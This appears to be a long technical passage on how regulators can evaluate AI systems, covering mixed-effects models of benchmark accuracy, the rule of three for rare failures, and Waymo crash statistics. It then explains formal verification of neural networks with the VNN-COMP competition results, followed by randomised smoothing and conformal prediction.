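*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two possible claims. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test. Generalised accuracy is performance on all the questions of the same kind that the test could have included. For software that always gives the same answer to the same letter, benchmark accuracy on the 500 letters is 85% with no uncertainty, and the margin of 3.1 points applies only to generalised accuracy. One model can be reliably better than another on the benchmark even when there is no good evidence that it is better on the wider set.

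The report estimates generalised accuracy with a generalised linear mixed model. This kind of model explains each right or wrong answer by the ability of the AI system and the difficulty of the question. It estimates a separate ability for each system, but treats the difficulties as random draws from one distribution, which is what lets it say something about questions outside the test. In its simplest form, for system *i*, question *j* and run *k*:

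*Y*ᵢⱼₖ ~ Bernoulli(*p*ᵢⱼ)

log(*p*ᵢⱼ/(1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)) = *α* + *β*ᵢ + *u*ⱼ, where *u*ⱼ ~ Normal(0, *σ*²)

*Y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *p* is the chance of a correct answer. The left side of the second line is the log-odds, a scale on which effects can be added without pushing a probability above 1 or below 0. On the right, *α* is a baseline, *β* is the system's ability relative to that baseline, and *u* is how easy the question is. A system with *α* + *β* = 1.73 has an 85% chance of correctly answering a question of medium difficulty (*u* = 0), 68% for a harder one (*u* = −1) and 94% for an easier one (*u* = 1). Its generalised accuracy is the average of *p* over the distribution of *u*.

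Keller and colleagues tried the method on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). According to NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary, the mixed model's accuracy estimates were close to the simple averages, but its confidence intervals for generalised accuracy were narrower. The textbook formula gave valid intervals for generalised accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

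The mixed model also showed patterns that an average hides. A group of models scored about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about tables of data and one about logical fallacies. Their results varied more from question to question on the table task, and more between runs of the same question on the fallacy task. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models.

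The mixed model's extra precision depends on additional assumptions, such as the bell-shaped distribution of difficulty in the version above. NIST points out that evaluators can check some of them. For a legal threshold, the simple average with a correction for shared sources is probably the better default, because a maker who fails has less to dispute. The mixed model is more useful for finding faults in the test. Neither method can correct for convenience sampling.

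### Rare failures and the rule of three

An 85% floor suits a draft that a doctor will check. For failures that kill people, the tolerable rate may be one in many thousands or millions, and a tester may never see such a failure. Even then, the number of trials completed without a failure limits how common it can be.

If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × log(1 − *p*) = log 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, log(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and so

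*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 trials if one fails. For the invented emergency brake, even 200 track runs without a failure would show only that it hits the dummy less than 1.5% of the time under the test conditions.

A system that only just meets the requirement will nearly always fail such a test. If its true failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, it has a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance, its true failure rate must be about 1 in 285,000.

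Butler and Finelli applied this reasoning to aircraft and other life-critical systems in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991). A common target in aviation is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this by testing takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with a thousand copies running day and night. Butler and Finelli also argued that engineers could not avoid the problem, as some had hoped, by having separate teams write several versions of a program. That approach assumes the versions will rarely fail together, and nobody can test that assumption at such low failure rates either.

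Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees *t* hours without a failure should put the chance of another *s* hours without one at *t*/(*t* + *s*). After a year without failure, they should therefore put the chance of a second such year at only 50%. Greater confidence requires other evidence, such as knowledge of the design, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could support claims as strong as one failure in a billion hours. Both papers concern conventional software, but the arithmetic also applies to neural networks because it doesn't depend on how the system works internally.

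American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND, found that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show a lower rate with 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

### What robotaxi mileage now supports

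Waymo's commercial fleet of self-driving cars has since covered almost that distance. The company reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same places, giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The third column below applies the rule of three to the human rates. The rate for deaths is RAND's national figure.

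| Outcome of crash | Human rate per million miles | Clean miles needed to show a lower rate | Waymo's rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 0.67 (82% lower) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 0.29 (82% lower) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 0.01 (95% lower) |
| Death | 0.011 | 275 million | No separate figure |

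The mileage is more than enough for the first three rows. Waymo's percentages imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. The 95% upper limit for a count of 3 is 8.8, so the true rate is probably at least 85% below the human one, if the human figure is right. Waymo doesn't count a crash in this category until it has the police report, so the count could rise, but the gap would still be large with twice as many crashes.

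An independent study supports the overall result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute that American insurers fund, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports and counted 64 crashes that a person would normally report to the police, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. They also found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure. Results varied widely by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the cars had driven relatively little.

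Claims about a single city need the same care. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta because its cars had none in 8.6 million miles there. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a rate of up to 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate there of 0.22. Average human drivers would have had no serious crashes over the same distance about 15% of the time.

Waymo's mileage does not yet support a claim about deaths. RAND's figure of 275 million miles assumes no deaths, and a single fatal crash would raise it to about 435 million. RAND's fatality rate also covers all American roads, while Waymo's comparison excludes freeways. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

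The comparison is also with the average driver. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) points out that this average includes drunk, tired and distracted people, so the result may not hold against an attentive, sober driver. Empty cars might account for part of the difference in injuries. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports from California data that Waymo now drives nearly half of its miles without a passenger. But crashes in which airbags deployed fell just as much, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. The figures do not cover other robotaxi companies, because those companies do not publish their driverless mileage. A low crash rate also does not show that a car meets every legal driving requirement.

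### What the calculation assumes

The rule of three, like the standard error, works only if the trials are independent. Cars running the same software can all make the same mistake on the same day, such as when a storm knocks out the traffic lights, and a clean record from ordinary days provides little evidence about that risk. In simulation, 30,000 trials generated from 30 scenarios are subject to the same design effect as Qiu's mathematics problems. People who search for a system's weak points, as attackers do, break the assumption altogether because they choose the trials that are most likely to fail.

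The trials must also take place under the conditions the claim covers. Waymo's record includes no appreciable driving in snow and excludes freeways. TechSpot has reported a recall of almost 3,900 Waymo cars for driving into freeway construction zones, and no number of miles on city streets could have set an upper limit on the rate of that failure. Conformal prediction, a way of attaching error rates to a model's outputs, depends on a similar match between test data and real use.

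The last assumption is that the system stays the same. Strictly speaking, the calculation starts again from zero after every update. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because dividing them would leave too little data for each. It relies on a separate internal process to approve new versions. Its pooled figures are good evidence about the service as a whole, but weaker evidence about the current release.

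Waymo drives millions of miles a week. At four million, for example, a new release with a clean record would need less than four weeks to show that it causes fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If it were as safe as the fleet has been so far, it would have about an 85% chance of a clean record over that distance. Showing that it causes fewer deaths would take at least 16 months, and the company would probably have replaced the release by then. The public bears the risk while those miles accumulate, so a regulator might limit the number of cars running a new release until it has passed the test for serious crashes.

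For software like the discharge-letter product, rerunning the test is cheap, and the regulator can compare the old and new versions letter by letter. Miller shows that this is more precise than comparing two separate scores, because both versions tend to do badly on the same items. With 500 letters and a correlation of 0.5 between the two versions' results, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.1 points instead of 4.4, so a loss of two points could still go unnoticed.

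Frequent updates also give a maker more chances to pass by luck. A product whose true rate is exactly 85% has about a 5% chance of passing the stricter test. If the maker submits ten such versions, each tested on new letters, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Regulators who let makers resubmit should therefore count the attempts and raise the passing score as the number grows.

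## The case for proof: how the behaviour of a neural network is verified

A proof covers every input in a stated set, whereas a test checks only a sample. A proof does not depend on trials being independent, and it holds even if an attacker searches the set for the worst input. Testing can only put an upper bound on how often a rare failure happens, but a proof can rule the failure out, provided that real inputs stay inside the set and the computer's calculations match the mathematics used in the proof.

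Proof can be applied to neural networks because a trained network is a fixed mathematical function. Even if it has millions of parameters (the numbers set during training) and nobody can explain why training produced those values, a program can still calculate what the function does over a whole range of inputs.

### The claim to prove

A verification problem consists of a network *f*, a set *X* of inputs and a property *P* of the outputs. The claim is:

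for every *x* in *X*, *f*(*x*) satisfies *P*

A verifier is a program that tries to settle such claims. It may find a proof, find a counterexample (an input in *X* whose output violates *P*), or give no answer because it ran out of time or its approximations were too coarse. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but accepting a proof usually means trusting the verifier.

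Together, *X* and *P* are the formal specification. Most research concerns local robustness, which is also the subject of ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard on formal methods for neural networks. For an image classifier, *X* is one image plus every version of it in which no pixel value changes by more than a small amount *ε*, and *P* is that the label stays the same. For the hypothetical emergency brake, *X* could be one photograph of a pedestrian plus every slightly brighter or darker version of it, but not all photographs that contain a pedestrian, because nobody has a formula for that set.

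Other properties are closer to what an engineer would want to know. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, has published three networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the properties to verify. One is robustness to changes in the sensor readings. Another is monotonicity, meaning that the estimate moves in only one direction as a reading shifts. "If-then" properties require the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the readings lie in certain ranges. Seven verifiers settled all 62 of these problems, proving that the property held in 45 and finding a counterexample in 17.

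Local robustness is proved for individual images, so researchers still have to choose a sample to test. They usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier has proved robustness. One network in the 2026 competition report labels 83.5% of 10,000 small test photographs correctly. For 66.0%, a verifier proved that no change of up to 2 steps on the 255-step brightness scale alters the label. The verifier ran out of time on another 6.6%, so the true share of robust images is between 66.0% and 72.6%. The proofs are exact for these images, but the percentage has a margin of error of about 0.9 points as an estimate for new photographs.

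The network had also been specially trained to be easier to verify. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes four times as large, was right about only 57.2% of the photographs, and its certified accuracy was 35.5%. A regulator who demands robustness to larger changes may therefore get a less accurate product.

### A worked example

Most networks alternate weighted sums with a simple non-linear function. The most common is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Here is a network with one input and two ReLUs:

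*y* = ReLU(*x* + 1) − ReLU(*x*), for *x* from −1 to 1

If *x* is negative, the second ReLU returns 0, so *y* = *x* + 1, which lies between 0 and 1. If *x* is zero or positive, *y* = (*x* + 1) − *x* = 1. The true range of *y* is therefore 0 to 1. Suppose the specification requires *y* to stay within this range. A verifier cannot check every case this way in a network with thousands of ReLUs, so it starts with bounds that are quick to calculate but may be too wide.

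The *interval bounds* method tracks the lowest and highest possible values through each step. The first ReLU lies between 0 and 2, and the second between 0 and 1. Subtracting the second from the first gives a lowest value of 0 − 1 = −1 and a highest value of 2 − 0 = 2, so the method proves only that *y* is between −1 and 2. It does not account for both ReLUs depending on the same *x*. The first can reach 2 only when *x* = 1, and the second is then 1, not 0.

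*Linear bounds* keep that connection. Over this range *x* + 1 is never negative, so the first ReLU simply returns *x* + 1. The second is undecided, because its input can have either sign. Its graph is flat up to 0 and then rises, so it lies on or below the straight line joining its two ends, which is (*x* + 1)/2. Replacing the second ReLU with this line gives

*y* ≥ (*x* + 1) − (*x* + 1)/2 = (*x* + 1)/2 ≥ 0

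which proves half of the specification. The other half needs a line that lies below the second ReLU. Any line *ax* with a slope *a* between 0 and 1 will do:

*y* ≤ (*x* + 1) − *ax* = 1 + (1 − *a*)*x* ≤ 2 − *a*

Both lines are valid, but a slope of 0 gives a bound of 2, no better than before, while a slope of 1 gives a bound of 1, which completes the proof. In a large network, the best slope for one ReLU depends on the property and on the slopes chosen for the other ReLUs, so verifiers search for good slopes by numerical optimisation.

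*Splitting* divides the problem into cases. For *x* from −1 to 0, the second ReLU outputs 0, so *y* = *x* + 1. For *x* from 0 to 1, the second ReLU outputs *x*, so *y* = 1. No ReLU is undecided in either half, so the bounds are exact and together give the true range.

If the specification had required *y* to stay below 0.9, no method could have proved it, and *x* = 0.5 would be a counterexample.

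### Four families of method

Solvers turn the question into a search for a counterexample. The constraints describe the network, the input set and a violation of the property, and if no values satisfy them all, the property holds. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver treats each undecided ReLU as an either-or choice, explores combinations of choices and uses each dead end to rule out others. Mixed-integer programming writes the same choice with a variable *z* that can only be 0 or 1. For the second ReLU in the example, with output *h*, the constraints are

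*h* ≥ 0, *h* ≥ *x*, *h* ≤ *z*, *h* ≤ *x* + 1 − *z*

Setting *z* = 0 forces *h* to be 0, and setting *z* = 1 forces *h* to equal *x*. Letting *z* take any value between 0 and 1 makes the problem much easier to solve but less exact. Adding the last two constraints then gives *h* ≤ (*x* + 1)/2, which is the upper line from the worked example.

Abstract interpretation passes a whole set of inputs through the network one layer at a time, using a simple shape that contains every possible value. Interval bounds use boxes. Zonotopes, which are more flexible shapes with parallel opposite sides, track which quantities depend on the same input. Linear bound propagation, the basis of the CROWN family of verifiers, instead replaces each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative with an upper and a lower line, and carries these bounds through to the output.

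In branch and bound, the verifier calculates bounds, and if they are too loose to prove the property, it splits the input range or an undecided ReLU into two cases and calculates new bounds for each. It drops a case once the bounds prove the property there.

| Method | Range proved for *y* |
|---|---|
| Intervals | −1 to 2 |
| Linear bounds, lower slope 0 | 0 to 2 |
| Zonotope (standard form) | 0 to 1.5 |
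| Linear bounds, lower slope 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Splitting at *x* = 0 | 0 to 1 |

The leading tools combine these ideas. α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, optimises the slopes, runs branch and bound on graphics processors and uses mixed-integer programming for some smaller networks. Comparing it with SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, shows how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple searches for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds with optimised slopes, but never splits. In the 2026 competition, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but completed only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982.

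### Soundness, completeness and cost

A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of a false claim. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds a proof or a counterexample. Interval bounds alone are sound but incomplete, since they cannot prove the example's specification even though it is true. Branch and bound can be complete for ReLU networks, because once every ReLU in a case is fixed as active or inactive, the remaining problem is linear.

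For a regulator, an unsound verifier is worse than one that often gives no answer, because it can certify a dangerous product rather than just delay the maker.

Complete verification can require a great deal of computation. Each undecided ReLU has two possible states, so *k* of them have up to 2ᵏ combinations. Ten give up to 1,024, and fifty give up to about a quadrillion. Good bounds let a verifier rule out most combinations without examining them, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. One set of competition problems illustrates why. Each problem is a logic puzzle of a type called 3-SAT, for which no fast general method is known, rewritten as a network with one hidden layer. A verifier that settles the network's property has also solved the puzzle.

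How hard a network is to verify depends on how it computes its answer as well as on what the answer is. The tool ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it gives the same outputs but has more undecided ReLUs, which makes the same property harder to verify. A regulator who requires proofs therefore also rewards makers for designing networks that are easy to verify.

### Reluplex and the aircraft collision-avoidance networks

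Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced the SMT-based verifier Reluplex in 2017. It extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, to handle ReLUs, splitting them into cases only when necessary. They tested it on networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's advice came from a table of about two gigabytes, and its developers had trained neural networks to approximate the table in far less memory.

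There are 45 of these networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has five inputs, 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Its five outputs are scores for the possible advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

One of the ten original properties covers an intruder that is directly ahead and approaching. The set *X* contains every combination of inputs that meets these conditions:

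- The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away.
- Its direction is within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead.
- Its heading differs from the aircraft's own by at least 3.10 radians, so it is flying almost directly towards the aircraft.
- The aircraft's own speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's is at least 960.

The property *P* is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. A proof covers the infinitely many situations in this set, which no simulation could do. But at these speeds the two aircraft would close the gap in less than a second. The property rules out an absurd answer without showing that the system gives advice in time to help. A regulator would therefore still need to validate the specification.

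Checking four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each makes 186 problems. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues limited each problem to 116 seconds, and three tools settled all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for many of them. But on a new set of 50 monotonicity problems for the same family of networks, four tools found a counterexample to every one.

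### What the verification competition shows

The VNN-COMP competition has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Tools run on equally priced cloud hardware with a time limit for each problem. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and an unanswered problem scores zero. A tool that guesses must therefore be right more than 15 times for every mistake to gain points overall. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100.

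*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 regular benchmarks, which at least half of the participants had voted for, and 9 extended ones. The 2026 competition had 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks. The table compares results on the regular benchmarks for the seven tools ranked in 2025 and for Vibecheck, which was new in 2026. Wrong answers include cases where a tool claimed a counterexample but failed to supply it.

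| Tool | 2025 place | Solved, of 2,699 | Wrong | 2026 place | Solved, of 3,373 | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 95% | 0 | 1 | 94% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | – | 2 | 92% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 90% | 5 | 4 | 78% | 94 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 78% | 0 | 3 | 79% | 0 |
| CORA | 4 | 69% | 2 | 6 | 53% | 1 |
| NNV | 5 | 41% | 0 | 5 | 59% | 0 |
| nnenum | 6 | 59% | 0 | 11 | 41% | 58 |
| SobolBox | 7 | 53% | 55 | 12 | 17% | 2 |

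The largest network in both years was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Each time, α,β-CROWN settled all 18 VGG-16 problems, which ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes across all 150,528 input values. Two vision transformers had fewer than 80,000 parameters each, yet α,β-CROWN settled only 61.5% of the problems for them in 2026. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. The size of the input set, the number of undecided units and the kind of non-linear function probably matter more.

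These percentages have the weaknesses of any benchmark score. Nearly a third of the 2026 problems came from one benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters. Without it, α,β-CROWN's share falls from 94% to 91%. Several organisers enter their own tools, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed 7 of the 24 regular benchmarks. The results show what verifiers can do on problems their developers consider worthwhile, which may differ from those a regulator would set.

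The competition results are weaker evidence of soundness. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they accept a reported proof unless some tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound", but in 2025 the organisers credited it with 1,122 such answers. In 2026 a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while no other tool reported more than 123. Since the designers had removed almost every problem with a known counterexample, a faulty verifier could have achieved the same score. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

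Some benchmarks address this directly. In the benchmark built from logic puzzles, the designer knows every answer, and SoundnessBench includes counterexamples that standard searches are unlikely to find. It would be better for the verifier to output a proof that a small, independent program can check, which the organisers call a longer-term goal. Such a proof would also reduce the need to trust the verifier's own code. For example, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built the verifier Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. A regulator could accept a checkable proof from Vibecheck without examining how the AI wrote the verifier.

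### Rounding errors

Most verifiers use real numbers to model a network's arithmetic, but computers store only a limited number of digits, so a proved property can be false on the machine. In the worked example, *y* equals exactly 1 for every *x* from 0 to 1. Take *x* = 0.50000006 on a computer that uses 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. The computer cannot store *x* + 1 exactly, so it rounds the sum to 1.5. Subtracting *x* then gives 0.99999994. A specification that requires *y* to be at least 1 therefore fails on this computer, even though it holds for real numbers.

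Such differences are usually tiny, but they matter when an output is close to a limit. They also vary between machines, because processors may add the same numbers in different orders. In 2025 Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine and not on another, so they published two rankings. One required counterexamples to violate the property exactly when rerun, and the other allowed a tolerance of one millionth.

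The choice of rule changed some results completely. On an image benchmark of 200 problems, NNV reported 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN reported 29 counterexamples, so they must have contradicted each other on at least 19 problems. NNV came first under the exact rule but last with the tolerance, when the organisers counted 19 of its proofs as wrong. Rounding may not explain all 19, because one of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees. On SoundnessBench, the exact rule gave α,β-CROWN credit for counterexamples to all 50 problems and CORA credit for proofs of 18 of them.

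For 2026 the organisers required the input of a counterexample to lie exactly within *X* and reran the network with one fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the result does not count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues describe this as a compromise. It makes the scoring reproducible but cannot settle which tool is right in a borderline case.

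Developers can avoid the problem by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so that the calculated range contains every result the computer could produce. PyRAT's developers say their tool is sound in this sense on ordinary processors, but they do not make the same claim for graphics processors, which they use for larger networks. A regulator can also write a margin into the specification. Requiring *y* to be at least 0.999 instead of 1 would make the rounding error in the example harmless. For a large network, someone would have to show that the margin exceeds the error that can build up across all its layers on the hardware customers will use.

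### Transformers and language models

Language models are transformers, which rely on a mechanism called attention. For each token (a word or part of a word), an attention head calculates how much weight to give every other token. The calculation multiplies quantities that all depend on the input and then applies an exponential function, so two straight lines no longer bound it as tightly as they bound a ReLU. The vision-transformer benchmark uses networks with a reduced number of layers and heads to keep the problems manageable, and these networks label only about 60% of test photographs correctly.

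*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies verification to three language models, BERT-tiny (4.4 million parameters) and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 (124 million and 355 million). The method uses a relative of the zonotope that represents products of inputs exactly and builds in the constraint that attention weights add up to 1.

Zhang and colleagues' strongest results concern the first layer. Earlier research had found two attention heads in the smaller GPT-2 that pick out a repeated name in a sentence. Zhang and colleagues checked, for 60 such sentences, whether each head's main target stays the same under every small change to the numbers that represent the tokens. At one size of change, they proved that the target stays the same in all 60 sentences for one head, but in only one sentence for the other. Inspecting the heads on single inputs had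 not revealed this difference.

For results that span several layers, including the model's choice of the next token, the evidence falls short of proof. The method replaces the layers with a linear approximation and needs a limit on the error this introduces. Zhang and colleagues estimate the limit from samples and multiply it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They call the certificates sound, and a search for counterexamples in 450 cases found none, but sampling could still miss the largest error. They can also prove a limit, but on a small artificial transformer it was at least 75 times as large as the sampled estimate. For the larger GPT-2, the method took about 45 minutes per sample and certified 41.1% of cases, while a search for failures found none in 90.9% of cases.

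The input sets are also very small. The changes typically reach only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so no set contains a sentence with a word replaced. Such a certificate therefore does not show how GPT-2 responds when a user rephrases a question. Widely used language models are thousands of times larger than GPT-2, and regulators cannot yet expect a proof about what one of them will write.

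A proof about a small component is more realistic. The safeNLP benchmark consists of two classifiers that could screen messages for a larger system. One recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other handles medical questions. A language model converts each message into 30 numbers, which a network with 128 ReLUs then uses to classify the message. The designers reworded each message in many ways and drew the smallest box that contains the resulting numbers. The specification requires the network to give every point in the box the same classification.

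In 2026 both α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 of these problems, proving 418 and finding counterexamples to 662. Some of the counterexamples may not correspond to any sentence a person could write, because most points in a box are not real messages. A proof covers every point in the box, but a new rewording could fall outside it. Verification covers only the small classifier, so the language model that turns words into numbers still has to be checked by testing.

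## Guarantees that hold with a stated probability or through a runtime safeguard

Three mechanisms can support a guarantee for a network that is too large to verify, because they treat it as a black box. Randomised smoothing and conformal prediction sample the network's outputs to give a probabilistic guarantee, which is a proved bound on how often the system fails under stated sampling assumptions. A runtime safeguard uses a simpler program to override the network when its decisions could lead to harm, without proving anything about the network itself.

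### Randomised smoothing

To classify a photograph by randomised smoothing, a program makes many copies of it, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on every copy and returns the most common label. A small change to the photograph shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the vote hardly changes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how large a change the vote can withstand. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the noise, *p*₁ the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and *p*₂ the probability that it gets the runner-up. The majority label then stays the same for every change smaller than

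*R* = (*s*/2)(*Q*(*p*₁) − *Q*(*p*₂))

*Q* is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, *Q*(0.99) is 2.33 because 99% of a standard normal distribution lies below 2.33. With *s* = 0.5, *p*₁ = 0.99 and *p*₂ = 0.01, *R* is about 1.16. The size of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to pixel values, which run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness).

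The proof is based on the worst possible network. Suppose there are two labels, A and B, and the network labels a share *p*₁ of the noisy copies A. An attacker then shifts the photograph in some direction. Of all networks with this share, the most vulnerable has a flat boundary between A and B, at right angles to the shift. For 99% of the copies to fall on the A side, the photograph must lie 2.33 × 0.5 = 1.16 from the boundary. As long as the shift is shorter than that distance, more than half of the copies stay on the A side. Every other network with the same share tolerates at least as large a shift.

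The theorem assumes nothing about the network's size or design, so it also covers networks far too large for branch and bound. But nobody can calculate *p*₁ exactly, so the tester has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to pick the label and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for *p*₁ with 99.9% confidence. Each certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and a maker who certifies 10,000 photographs should allow for about ten wrong certificates.

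The number of copies also limits the radius. If 10,000 copies all get the same label, the lower limit for *p*₁ is 99.93%. This uses the same arithmetic as the rule of three, but at a higher confidence level. With *s* = 0.5, *R* cannot exceed 1.60. More noise raises this cap but makes the photographs harder to recognise.

### What a radius in pixel space covers

A radius of 1 covers an attack that changes one pixel value by all 255 brightness steps, 100 values by 25 steps each, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. A typical input photograph has 150,528 values, and making every one a single step brighter is a change of length 1.52, which falls outside the radius of 1.16 in the example. Turning the camera slightly or adding fog usually changes the pixels far more. The certificate also concerns whether the network's answer is stable, not whether it is correct, so a network that consistently mistakes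 a pedestrian for a signpost can have a large radius.

The way a certificate measures changes to the input has to match the threat. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to a language model that detects attacks on computer networks. Its certificates cover changes up to a given total length, but its test attacks limited the change to each feature separately. The detector withstood these attacks more often than its certified accuracy required, which is reassuring, but the certificate does not cover them. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) tries to certify robustness to changes in what a picture shows, but has so far been tested on only 100 face photographs.

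Certified accuracy has risen considerably on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, before classifying it. They also train the classifier on the diffusion model's worst mistakes. The table compares their results with those from 2019 and gives ordinary accuracy in brackets.

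| Radius | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 74% (79%) |
| 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 64% (79%) |
| 2.0 | 19% (57%) | 40% (68%) |
| 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 29% (68%) |

The 2025 figures come from 100 photographs, so the 64% figure has a margin of error of about 9 points. Each column also combines results from classifiers with different noise levels, using the best one for each radius, whereas a product normally has only one classifier. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) addresses this by letting the noise level vary with the input. A regulator who sets a threshold for certified accuracy should specify the radius and require all the figures to come from the version on sale.

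Smoothing is slow. In 2019 it took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph. Labelling a photograph without a certificate, using 100 noisy copies, took 0.15 seconds, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels about two metres. With that many copies, the classifier declined to label 12% of photographs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) speeds up certification almost tenfold by passing the noise through a linear approximation of the network. A regulator would want to know how those certificates account for the approximation error.

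*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids sampling by building a network in which a change to the input can never cause a larger change in the output. The top label's lead over the others then gives the certified radius directly, with no sampling error. The largest model has two billion parameters and a certified accuracy of 22.4% on ImageNet at radius 1, up to 8 points better than earlier networks of this kind. Smoothing reaches nearly three times that figure, so a regulator who insists on certainty for each certificate must currently accept much lower accuracy.

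### Conformal prediction

Smoothing protects a single input against an attacker, while conformal prediction controls how often a system is wrong over many ordinary cases by letting it give several answers when a single answer is too uncertain.

A hypothetical hospital uses a model that reads chest X-rays and assigns a probability to each possible diagnosis. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes a method for turning such probabilities into a list of diagnoses for each patient. The hospital first collects 99 calibration cases, which are X-rays that were not used to develop the model and whose diagnoses doctors have confirmed. Each case's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis, so a higher score means a worse prediction. The hospital then finds the 90th smallest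 score. If that score is 0.8, the system lists, for each new patient, every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 20%. For a patient with probabilities of 55% for pneumonia, 30% for heart failure and 10% for bronchitis, the list contains pneumonia and heart failure.

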